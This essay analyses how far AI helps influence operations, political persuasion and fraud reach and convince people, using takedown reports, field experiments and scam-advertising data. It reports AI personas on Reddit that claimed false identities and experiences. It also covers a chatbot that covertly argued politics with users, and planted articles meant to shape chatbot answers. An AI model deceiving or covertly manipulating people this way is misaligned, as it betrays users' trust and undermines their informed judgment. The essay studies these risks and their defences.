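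Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sorts influence operations into six categories. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation either reaches several communities on one platform or stays in one community across several platforms. A Category Three operation reaches several communities on several platforms. An operation enters Category Four when mainstream media amplify it, and Category Five when a celebrity, political candidate or other prominent person does. Category Six is for operations that trigger a policy response or other concrete action, and for any that include a call for violence.

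An outsider can observe all of these soon after a post appears. According to a Brookings interview with Nimmo, he designed the scale so that analysts would not have to measure changes in the targets' behaviour. It therefore records where a message went, and only indirectly how many people saw it. Rybar, a Russian network, has 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. In February 2026 OpenAI put a content farm for Rybar in Category Three because no mainstream outlet had repeated its material. In the same report, OpenAI put an operation whose largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers in Category Four because African news sites had published its articles. This operation may well have had fewer readers than the Rybar content farm.

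Ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI first placed Stop News in Category Three, largely because a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and other organisations appeared to have announced partnerships with the operation's fake news sites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add the announcements to the organisations' websites without their knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category Two.

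| Date of report | Operation | What AI did | Channels | Visible audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | Wrote, edited and translated posts and articles | Social media and websites | Little genuine engagement | Two or lower |
| October 2024, updated October 2025 | Stop News (Russia) | Wrote articles, comments and video scripts; made images | Fake news sites, X, YouTube, TikTok | About 1,900 followers each on YouTube and TikTok in 2025 | Three, later Two |
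| February 2026 | Fish Food (Russia's Rybar network) | Wrote and translated posts and batches of comments | X, Telegram | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one prompt | High Three |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone (several countries) | Wrote and translated articles; wrote comments | Facebook pages, Argentine news sites | A few hundred followers per page | Low Four |
| February 2026 | No Bell (Russia) | Wrote long articles and posts | Facebook pages, African news sites | About 3,000 followers on the largest page | Low Four |
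| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon (China) | Wrote comments; made and edited images | Mainly X | No meaningful spread | No rating |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs (China) | Wrote comments; drew cartoons | X | Little or no engagement | One |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute (Russia) | Wrote promotional posts and replies; made logos | Telegram, X, Substack, LinkedIn, Facebook | 10,000 to 20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low Three |
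| October 2026 | Dark Clark (Russia) | Wrote internal reports, fake documents and audio scripts | A front research centre, social media, news outlets | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response | Five |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Polished articles and pitches; wrote comments | About a dozen news outlets, social media | One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers | Four |

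### Posts that found few readers

OpenAI's first detailed report on influence operations, in May 2024, covered five of them. None rose above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. All five mixed AI output with material from people. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI let them write more and translate better but did not help with their main problem, distribution, and that operators who could generate content would still struggle without a credible way to get it to an audience.

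Several later cases fit that description. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns. In one, operators posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They linked their comments to real news stories about power prices, which already worried many Americans, yet OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. The other campaign attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and appeared to be connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI needs data centres and was itself a target, so it had a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of both campaigns. That makes its finding that they had almost no effect more believable.

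The Chinese law-enforcement user's reports suggest that posting in volume did little to make up for a small audience. According to one report, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. Even that count may overstate the public's interest, because the user had reason to make the unit look good and the operation's own accounts could have done some of the sharing.

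The Rybar case provides the clearest evidence of why some posts are widely seen and others are ignored. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One tweet had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote all the tweets, so differences between models cannot explain the gap. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were the more likely cause, and it thought targeted advertisements had played a similar part in a romance scam described in the same report.

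This comes close to testing whether reach limits an operation, but the operators did not assign tweets to accounts at random and may have given the best line to the biggest account. There were also only six tweets, and the comparison doesn't show whether a better model would have won more views for all of them. Follower counts don't fully explain views, either. Stop News posted 56 videos on its TikTok channel, which had about 1,900 followers, and many of the videos used an AI-generated newsreader. The most popular got 63,300 views and the least popular 87. The difference must have come from something other than the size of the following, such as the subject, the timing or TikTok's recommendations. On platforms that recommend posts to strangers, a more appealing video can therefore reach more people.

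Some operators may not need much of an audience. The Trolling Stone operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentine police had arrested, and employed a contractor in Pakistan. Its instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. Most of the comments were replies to the operation's own articles, and OpenAI thought the activity was meant to create the appearance of engagement. A client who pays for visible activity may be satisfied with posts that almost nobody else reads, in which case AI helps the contractor earn money even if it does nothing for the client's cause.

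### Borrowed audiences

The operations with the widest reach published through outlets run by other people. In No Bell, a Russian user wrote articles on African politics, many of which appeared under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a doctoral graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin existed, and his author photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. News sites had published 53 articles under his name. Trolling Stone, whose typical Facebook posts received fewer than ten reactions, also got some articles onto regional news sites in Argentina.

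OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two larger examples. The Iranian one is the most useful for comparison because the operators tried two methods. They used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. They also invented seven journalists, polished long articles with ChatGPT and pitched them to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators had no comparable following of their own and reached that one by getting an editor to accept their work.

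The number of people who read the articles is less clear. A Facebook follower of a news outlet may never see a particular story, and many of the articles drew few comments or reactions, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). NBC News found at least 21 pieces by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, but another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can publish without prior review by an editor.

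AI may have helped the operators reach more people, as well as write faster, where an editor decided what to publish. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the Iranians' language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. If Linvill is right, Nimmo's 2024 distinction between generating content and distributing it does not hold for every channel. Editors judge unknown writers largely by their writing, so a better model can get operators into outlets that would previously have rejected them. Good prose helps less on a platform that removes or ignores a new account because of its history.

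Dark Clark, the Russian operation, received a higher rating but relied less on AI. Its centrepiece was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. The operators invented a leader for it, Mia Clark, and recruited real researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These researchers seem to have written most of the centre's publications. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, although they also produced fake documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, from May 2026, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

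The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. A human forger could have written a fluent letter to a school, and the story spread because journalists and a politician found it useful.

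Johnson describes the October cases as the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported, although the company had already placed No Bell and Trolling Stone at the low end of Category Four in February. OpenAI said the October operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. NPR likewise compares the Russian centre to a fake news outlet run in 2020 by people linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory".

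Using well-known names does not always bring an influence operation a large audience. The International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel, listed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that investigators checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One listed author did not know that the site was using her name until Fortune (2026) contacted her. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank. Its social media posts typically had few views, and most of the campaign's visible audience was on Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Unlike Godsin's articles, the institute's work stayed mostly on its own site, so readers had to go there to see it.

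Kapoor and Narayanan studied 78 deepfakes from the 2024 elections, using cases that the magazine WIRED had collected rather than a model provider's records. They judged that half involved no intent to deceive. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. This supports their claim that deceptive content was already cheap to make. It is weaker evidence about reach, because they did not measure how many people saw each item, and journalists could list only the fakes they had noticed.

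### What the reports miss

OpenAI's cases include only operations that were caught using its models, so careless operators are probably overrepresented. Linvill pointed out that the Russians' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut for office work helped get them caught. A more disciplined group could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where OpenAI could not read its prompts. The Chinese user described teams that had tried this, and OpenAI learned of it only because the user brought the teams' status reports to ChatGPT.

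Success can also make an operation easier to notice, since fact-checkers and governments respond to stories that spread. But they can identify a story as false without finding out who made it, so an operation can reach an audience for a long time before anyone recognises it. An Ecuadorian fact-checker had examined one of Dark Clark's false claims by March 2026 and Bolivia denied another in May, but OpenAI did not publicly connect them to the operation until October. The Iranian articles began to appear in July 2025, 15 months before the takedown.

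This makes the rise in ratings hard to interpret. The highest category in OpenAI's reports rose from Two in May 2024 to Five in October 2026, while models improved greatly. AI may have made operators better at placing articles. Investigators may also have become better at tracing planted stories, or happened to catch operators who preferred older methods. The operators in the most successful case on the list used AI mostly for internal reports, which doesn't fit the first explanation well.

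Low ratings have more than one possible cause too. Platforms took down many of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days, and Meta banned the Facebook pages that No Bell used. Early removal is consistent with the claim that distribution limits these operations, but the reason for the limit affects how easily it could change. If strangers ignore propaganda from unknown accounts, operations will reach few people whatever the platforms do. If removal keeps audiences small, a platform that dismissed its investigators could quickly loosen the limit, and cheap AI content would become more useful to the operators.

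A large audience doesn't prove influence either. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation. None of the Breakout Scale's evidence includes such a comparison. The Polish politician's statement put Dark Clark in Category Five, but a far-right politician might have attacked Bandera's admirers anyway.

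Some operations target only a small audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticises the Breakout Scale for missing campaigns that do not depend on wide exposure. One of its examples, reported in April 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is a service that used AI-run personas to promote political messages for paying clients. Anthropic thought such operations required a measure of how well they built relationships and joined communities. The Chinese harassment campaign raises the same problem. Its operators claimed to have filed thousands of abusive reports against Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, and X did restrict Hui's account, although OpenAI could not confirm that the reports were the reason. Such an attack needs to reach only the victim or a platform's complaints system. OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap in a case it called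 Vague Focus. It rated the public posts at the low end of Category Two but lacked the evidence to assess the operation's covert approaches to individuals.

Leaks can reveal operations that OpenAI did not detect through ChatGPT. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University drew attention to internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. The documents described a system for running realistic false personas, and the company had compiled files on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied building a network of bots or doing psychological profiling. The documents are evidence that a company outside OpenAI's view had ambitious plans and the data to pursue them, but they do not show how many people it reached.

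One way to estimate how many operations remain hidden is to compare lists from separate investigators, as biologists do when they estimate an animal population by catching, marking and catching again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI finds 40 operations in a year and a social platform finds 30. If 20 are on both lists, OpenAI has caught two-thirds of those the platform found. If it catches the same share of all operations, there are about 60. If only 2 are on both lists, the estimate rises to 600:

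total operations ≈ (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both

The real lists are not independent, because OpenAI began at least two of its investigations with information from Meta. Shared leads increase the overlap, which makes the estimate of undetected operations too low. The method also undercounts operations that are good at evading every investigator.

A count of hidden operations would not show whether they succeeded, so researchers could also compare the audiences of operations exposed by leaks, defectors or court cases with those of operations in takedown reports. If the first group had reached far more people, the reports would be missing the successes. If both groups had similarly small audiences, that would suggest that large audiences are hard to reach. Platforms could also report how many views each account received before its removal, which would show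 whether its audience was still growing at that point.

To test whether AI itself helps with reach, platforms could look at accounts whose operators began using AI on a known date and check whether their views rose afterwards by more than those of similar accounts. For planted articles, the share of pitches that editors accepted matters most. If the Iranian operators sent 120 pitches to place nearly 100 articles, AI had made them convincing as freelance journalists. If they sent 10,000, AI mainly helped them write enough pitches to get articles placed despite a high rejection rate.

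## How AI can widen reach as well as improve content

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI makes content cheaper but leaves the cost of reaching people unchanged. If AI lowers that cost too, their argument is much weaker. In the earlier example with invented prices, free content let $1,000 reach about 111,000 people. Halving the price of distribution as well would raise that to about 222,000.

An early version of this objection appeared in Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs*, a newsletter essay whose author had discussed the subject with Kapoor. Large platforms filter everything users post and are most suspicious of new accounts. The essay suggested that propagandists could train a language model to write text that looks authentic enough to pass these filters. Platforms that judge posts mainly by their wording would suffer most. Much moderation relies instead on IP addresses and account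 behavior, which better prose does not change, so the essay predicted that companies with stronger checks, such as Meta, would cope.

### Accounts that build a reputation

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a paper from June 2025, takes the objection further. A swarm is a group of AI-run personas that secretly coordinate and operate around the clock. They join real communities, talk to members and keep testing which messages get a response. One danger is false consensus, since a person who would ignore a single stranger may take notice when a group seems to agree. Governments have long paid people to run fake personas, but each employee can keep up only so many convincing characters. If AI removes that limit, an operation could build its own audience instead of buying one from influencers or content farms.

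Researchers at the University of Zurich came closest to a field test when they ran AI accounts on Reddit without telling its users. From November 2024 to March 2025, the accounts posted in r/ChangeMyView, a community of almost 4 million people where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

According to the extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also saw another model's guesses about the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the user's earlier posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. A researcher reviewed every reply before it went up.

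Personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent and replies in the community's own style 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human replies. Personalisation added very little, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments.

The gap between AI and human replies is less certain than it looks, because the researchers randomised posts among the AI treatments but not between AI and people, and many human replies may have been casual remarks. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing the AI with experts, active users who had already won at least 30 deltas. The personalised replies did better than 98 per cent of these experts. The AI accounts had answered 1,061 posts, but the analysis covered only 478 because the rest had since disappeared from the site. If users who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their posts, the measured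 success rate would be too high.

The accounts gained an audience, collecting more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. No user said they suspected that AI had written the comments. Karma comes from readers' votes, so people other than the original posters must have read and liked some of the replies, but it doesn't measure how many people read them. The accounts averaged nine or ten points for each post they answered, which could mean steady mild approval or a few very popular comments.

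This is a much better reception than most of the operations in OpenAI's takedown reports received, and the choice of channel probably explains much of the difference. People in r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them, so even an account with no followers can expect the original poster to read a relevant reply. A persona that started arguing about tariffs in a gardening group wouldn't have that advantage.

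Reddit later allowed the community's moderators to release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts, in *How Far Did They Go?* In 43 per cent of these comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma. About 65 per cent appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model does not have. The accounts relied more on authority and outside sources than human commenters did, and their tone was more adversarial. A platform might be able to use these differences to detect AI accounts, although an operator could instruct a newer model to avoid them.

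Jaidka and Ahmed could not tell which model or treatment had produced each comment, so their analysis does not show whether the false identities made the replies more persuasive. They did find that the accounts had only modest standing, with publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas each, well below the 30 that the Zurich team required of an expert.

The experiment also didn't test the central claim about swarms. The 1,532 comments were spread across 1,515 discussions, so a discussion almost never had more than one AI comment, and the accounts could not create an impression of agreement. A researcher also checked every comment, so the experiment didn't show that such accounts can run without human labour.

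The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community in April. Reddit banned the accounts, its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the lead researcher received a formal warning. After that reaction, a university is unlikely to run the obvious follow-up, in which several AI accounts join the same discussion.

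Fake accounts that only repeat a slogan look much less promising. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, uncovered hundreds of them arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that a one-line comment from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind on the subject. That is a reasonable guess, but Tadepalli has no measurement to support it.

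### Calls and texts to voters

Campaigns could phone huge numbers of voters long before language models existed. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* describes a 2006 study of 463,529 Republican voters in Texas. The political scientists James Gimpel and Daron Shaw had randomly chosen voters receive an automated call from a credible source. The calls changed neither turnout nor preferences. A recording can't answer questions or respond to objections. That used to require a volunteer or a paid canvasser, but AI can now do it instead.

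AI can already hold phone conversations. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 4,300 American adults discussed politics by phone with an AI caller. Male-sounding and female-sounding callers were about equally persuasive. Because the researchers paired the participants with the callers, the experiment did not measure how many voters would answer a call from an unknown number and stay on the line. In April 2026, a Republican operative still described persuasive AI phone calls as something for the future, according to an Axios story summarised in AInauten's *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI, Dems not so much*.

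The use of AI in text messages was further along by the November midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns gave chatbots approved material and let them text voters. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. One candidate who used them, the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes bots that imitate the candidate's way of speaking. The firm Convos lets voters text the same number again at any time before the election, as its co-founder explained in KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*.

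Tadepalli cites a campaign that told CBS News that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. The response rate is not far above the 1.2 per cent of people who typed anything after seeing Chen and colleagues' Meta advertisement with a $1 reward. Even if every reply led to a conversation with the 5-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues found in their survey experiment, texting a million voters would win only about 850 supporters.

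AI has nearly removed the limit on how many conversations a campaign's staff can hold, and the next limit is voters' willingness to reply. This helps a campaign much more if it had too few volunteers to talk to every willing voter than if it already had enough.

Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of it. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence against AI persuasion, because the failure of advertisements is little guide to the effect of conversations. Polling errors of several points would also hide an effect of a few tenths of a point, the most that these response rates could produce.

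People may also think less of campaigns that use AI openly. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), researchers asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them through either a human or a chatbot. Participants judged the outreach more harshly when it came from AI, and also when it aimed to persuade. They might react differently to a real message. A covert operator can avoid the penalty for using AI by passing the chatbot off as human, at least until someone finds out.

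### Chatbots that people already use

More than a billion people now use AI chatbots, which makes the takeover that Chen, Kalla and Le feared more tempting. A chatbot's owner, a government with power over the owner, or an intruder could instruct the chatbot to favour one side. Such an instruction seems to matter more than a model's default political lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that telling a model to argue for a side sharply increased its persuasive effect, while models that gave information in their usual way had no detectable effect.

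The best test of covert control is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people. The researchers built their own chatbot and randomly divided participants into three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a version that argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. The other two groups used the ordinary version, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

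Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The covert chatbot did some of each, because users could see its arguments but not its purpose. Its weak effect is reassuring about the risk of a takeover, but it could mean either that the policy seldom came up or that the chatbot raised it often and failed to convince users. In the first case, a more persuasive model would have changed little. Someone in control of a chatbot could make it raise the policy more often, but users would then be more likely to notice.

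Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Chen and colleagues' advertisement gives a rough idea of how much this matters. As an illustration, suppose that 0.9 per cent of a chatbot's users would choose such a conversation, the same share that exchanged at least two messages after seeing the advertisement. A shift of 21 points among them is an average of about 0.2 points across all users:

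0.009 × 21 points ≈ 0.19 points

Covert argument that moved users by an average of 1 point would then have about five times the total effect of open persuasion, even though open persuasion has a much larger effect on each person who meets it. Open persuasion would match that total only if nearly 5 per cent of users agreed to it. The comparison is rough, because people who already use a chatbot may be more willing to talk politics with it than people who see an advertisement on Facebook.

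It also depends on whether the 1-point effect is real. If the three groups were of equal size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations between two of them, which is more than the measured effect. On the simplest analysis, the true effect could lie between a slight backlash and about 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the open conversation's effect. Comparing each person's answers before and after would narrow this range, but the range would have to shrink by about 60 per cent to exclude zero. The 1-point effect therefore probably does not differ reliably from zero, and the fivefold advantage of covert argument may not exist.

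The uncertainty matters because the potential audience is large. Among 10 million users, a real shift of 1 percentage point would be 100,000 people. A manipulator would probably win over fewer, because the experimental chatbot argued against whatever each participant believed, while someone promoting one side can convert only people who do not already agree with it. If half of the users already agreed, the number would fall to 50,000. The experiment also covered only one economic policy, and people may hold more firmly to their choice of candidate.

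People who don't control a chatbot can try to influence the text it uses. Chatbots learn from text on the web, and many also search it for answers, so planted articles could reach people who never visit the site that published them. The paper on malicious swarms lists contaminated training data as one of the risks. If this works, a fake think tank with hardly any readers could still be useful to its operators, and the Breakout Scale would not measure the effect.

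American parties are already interested in legitimate versions of this. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that strategists in both parties are trying to work out how to influence what chatbots tell voters. It cites an estimate by Evertune, an AI-marketing company, that chatbots receive 650,000 prompts about politics a week. If the estimate covers only the United States, that is about one prompt a week for every 400 adults. Evertune's business depends on clients caring about chatbots, so it had little reason to give a low estimate.

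Evidence that planted material changes opinions is still lacking. Someone who plants an article has less control than Velez and colleagues had, because the chatbot may ignore the article, contradict it or set it beside better sources. The small effect they found therefore suggests that planting would usually change established opinions little. Their finding is a poorer guide to obscure factual questions, such as whether an unknown candidate once faced criminal charges, because few other sources may cover the question and the user may have no earlier belief about the answer.

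### Defences and limited attention

The Zurich researchers urged platforms to build better ways to detect AI accounts. Their experiment suggests that readers will not spot them, since nobody in a community devoted to careful argument voiced a suspicion in four months. Checks on the accounts themselves are more promising, because an operation with a thousand personas needs a thousand accounts that the platform accepts. Losing an account is a bigger setback for a swarm than for an ordinary spammer, because the swarm also loses the reputation that the persona spent months building.

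On phones, too, Apple's iOS 26 filters some messages from unknown senders, according to *What's Actually Different About Texting in the 2026 Midterms*, a blog post from a company that sells texting software. The company also thinks voters have become choosier about which texts they answer. Both claims deserve some weight because they go against the company's interest in telling customers that texting works, but the post gives no figures for either effect.

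Warnings can make people harder to persuade once a message has reached them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings reduced AI's persuasive effect by about 46 per cent. Labelling a chatbot as an AI may not be enough, since the label made no detectable difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Warnings also have to reach people, and those running covert personas will not provide them.

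AI does not give people more time to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the members of a forum write 1,000 comments a day and have time for 10,000 views, spread evenly across all comments. If AI accounts add 100 comments, those comments get about 900 views. If they add 10,000, those comments get about 9,100. Posting a hundred times as many comments brings only about ten times as many views, and the total cannot exceed 10,000 however many the accounts add.

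But by then the AI accounts would have taken about nine-tenths of the forum's attention from its human members. Automated accounts can win a large share of a small community's attention without enlarging the audience. They could also destroy the community, because members who find that most replies come from machines may stop reading or move to a forum that checks who its users are.

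## Fraud: reaching victims, convincing them and collecting the money

A fraudster can succeed with a much smaller audience than a propagandist needs to affect an election, because one victim's savings can pay for thousands of failed attempts. But the fraudster has to pay to contact strangers, talk with those who respond, and collect the money in a way that no bank can reverse. How much AI helps depends on which of these costs is largest, and that differs between a $100 order for pills and a $100,000 investment.

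### The price of contact

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a real spam operation to measure how many people buy from spam. The operation used Storm, a network of infected computers (a botnet) that criminals controlled without the owners' knowledge. The researchers ran some of the machines that relayed Storm's instructions and changed the links in the outgoing emails, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website. This let them count would-be customers without taking anyone's money.

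One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, the botnet sent almost 350 million of the altered emails, and 28 people placed orders, about one for every 12.5 million emails. The orders would have brought in $2,731.88.

Commercial spammers at the time reportedly charged a little under $80 to deliver a million emails. At that price the campaign would have cost more than $25,000, or nearly $1,000 for each sale of about $100. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably selling the pills themselves and so did not pay the retail price for spam. The researchers had diverted about 1.5 per cent of the botnet, and estimated that the whole of it could have earned $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam, though a pharmacy programme probably took half of that.

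Better writing would have been worth much more to some spammers than to others. A spammer who paid the retail price to send emails could have doubled sales and still lost most of the money spent. Storm's operators could send extra emails for almost nothing, so doubling sales would have roughly doubled their income.

Response rates also varied by country, and were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States. The ranking was much the same whether a campaign advertised the pharmacy or tried to spread Storm itself, so Kanich and colleagues thought that spam filters and public awareness explained most of the variation. They also warned strongly against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns. The rate is sales per email sent, so it doesn't separate emails that filters stopped from those that people read and ignored.

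Scammers also buy advertisements on social media. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects a 2025 series on these advertisements, based on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In late 2024 Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. These estimates imply that scammers paid about $1.30 per thousand views, about 16 times what spammers paid to send a thousand emails in 2008.

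Meta also projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from scams and banned goods. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called that estimate rough and said it included many legitimate advertisements, but gave no corrected figure. Even if the true figure is half of the $7 billion, scammers spend heavily to reach victims, which suggests that they cannot easily reach enough of them for free.

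Horwitz tested how hard it was to buy advertisements for a scam on Meta. He told three advertising agencies that he wanted to break Meta's rules, and each set up an account for him for $30 or less plus a commission. With a budget of about $300, he ran advertisements offering an impossible return on investment. They reached more than 20,000 people and drew more than three dozen inquiries, and he told everyone who inquired that he was a reporter. Meta's own AI tool suggested a more enticing version of his pitch, so he didn't need a separate language model to write persuasively.

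If Horwitz spent the whole budget, each inquiry cost about $8. A scam that took $10,000 from each victim could cover that cost if 1 inquirer in 1,200 paid. Contact was the main expense for a spammer selling $100 worth of pills, but it may be a minor one for an investment scammer, who has much more to gain from each victim and must spend weeks winning their trust.

Scammers can also reach people for free. Meta estimated that its users met another 22 billion such scam attempts a day, including fake classified advertisements and dating profiles. In Canada, someone took over the Facebook account of an air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment. A former army officer who had worked with her lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues lost money. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down. The victims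 trusted the messages because they trusted her, so the stolen account helped the scammer more than better-written messages could have.

### When a platform turns scammers away

If scammers depend on a platform for contact, shutting them out should reduce how many scams people see there. Meta came close to testing this on its Chinese advertisers, who are allowed to sell to foreigners although China bans Facebook. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut revenue from scams, illegal gambling and other banned content from 19 per cent of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue to 9 per cent. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new agencies. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent. Stone told Reuters that the team had always been temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not ordered its closure.

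The share fell when enforcement tightened and rose when it relaxed, which is good evidence that a platform can limit access to its users. It is weaker evidence about harm, because nobody measured what victims lost in those months. Some of the advertisers may also have moved to other platforms while Meta kept them out.

Meta has also tried charging scammers more. It bans an advertiser only when its software is at least 95 per cent certain of fraud, and it makes advertisers it suspects with less certainty pay extra to win its ad auctions. According to Stone, tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Higher ad prices presumably drive out scams with thin margins first, since an operation that makes $10,000 from a victim can absorb a surcharge that would make selling fake handbags unprofitable.

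Taiwan provides the clearest test of a legal rule. In 2024 it required large platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the threatened fines, $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, would exceed the company's profit on the island, and Meta complied. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29 per cent in the places that required it, which included Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that they fell much further over the following year, by 96 per cent for investment scams and 94 per cent for impersonation.

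The smaller figure is the better estimate of the effect of verification alone, because the ministry's figures cover particular kinds of scam and also reflect software that scans advertisements, a website for public complaints and cooperation with private companies. Both figures leave out effects abroad. When Meta blocked an advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often to users in other countries, and its staff wrote that the harm would move with the advertisements. Verification in one country can therefore protect that country's residents well but do much less to reduce harm worldwide.

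AI may make verification easier to evade. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that advertisers used AI tools to produce fake documents in case Meta asked for them. Here AI helps advertisers reach people rather than persuade them, since the documents serve only to get the ads shown. Propellerfish did not measure how often the forgeries worked.

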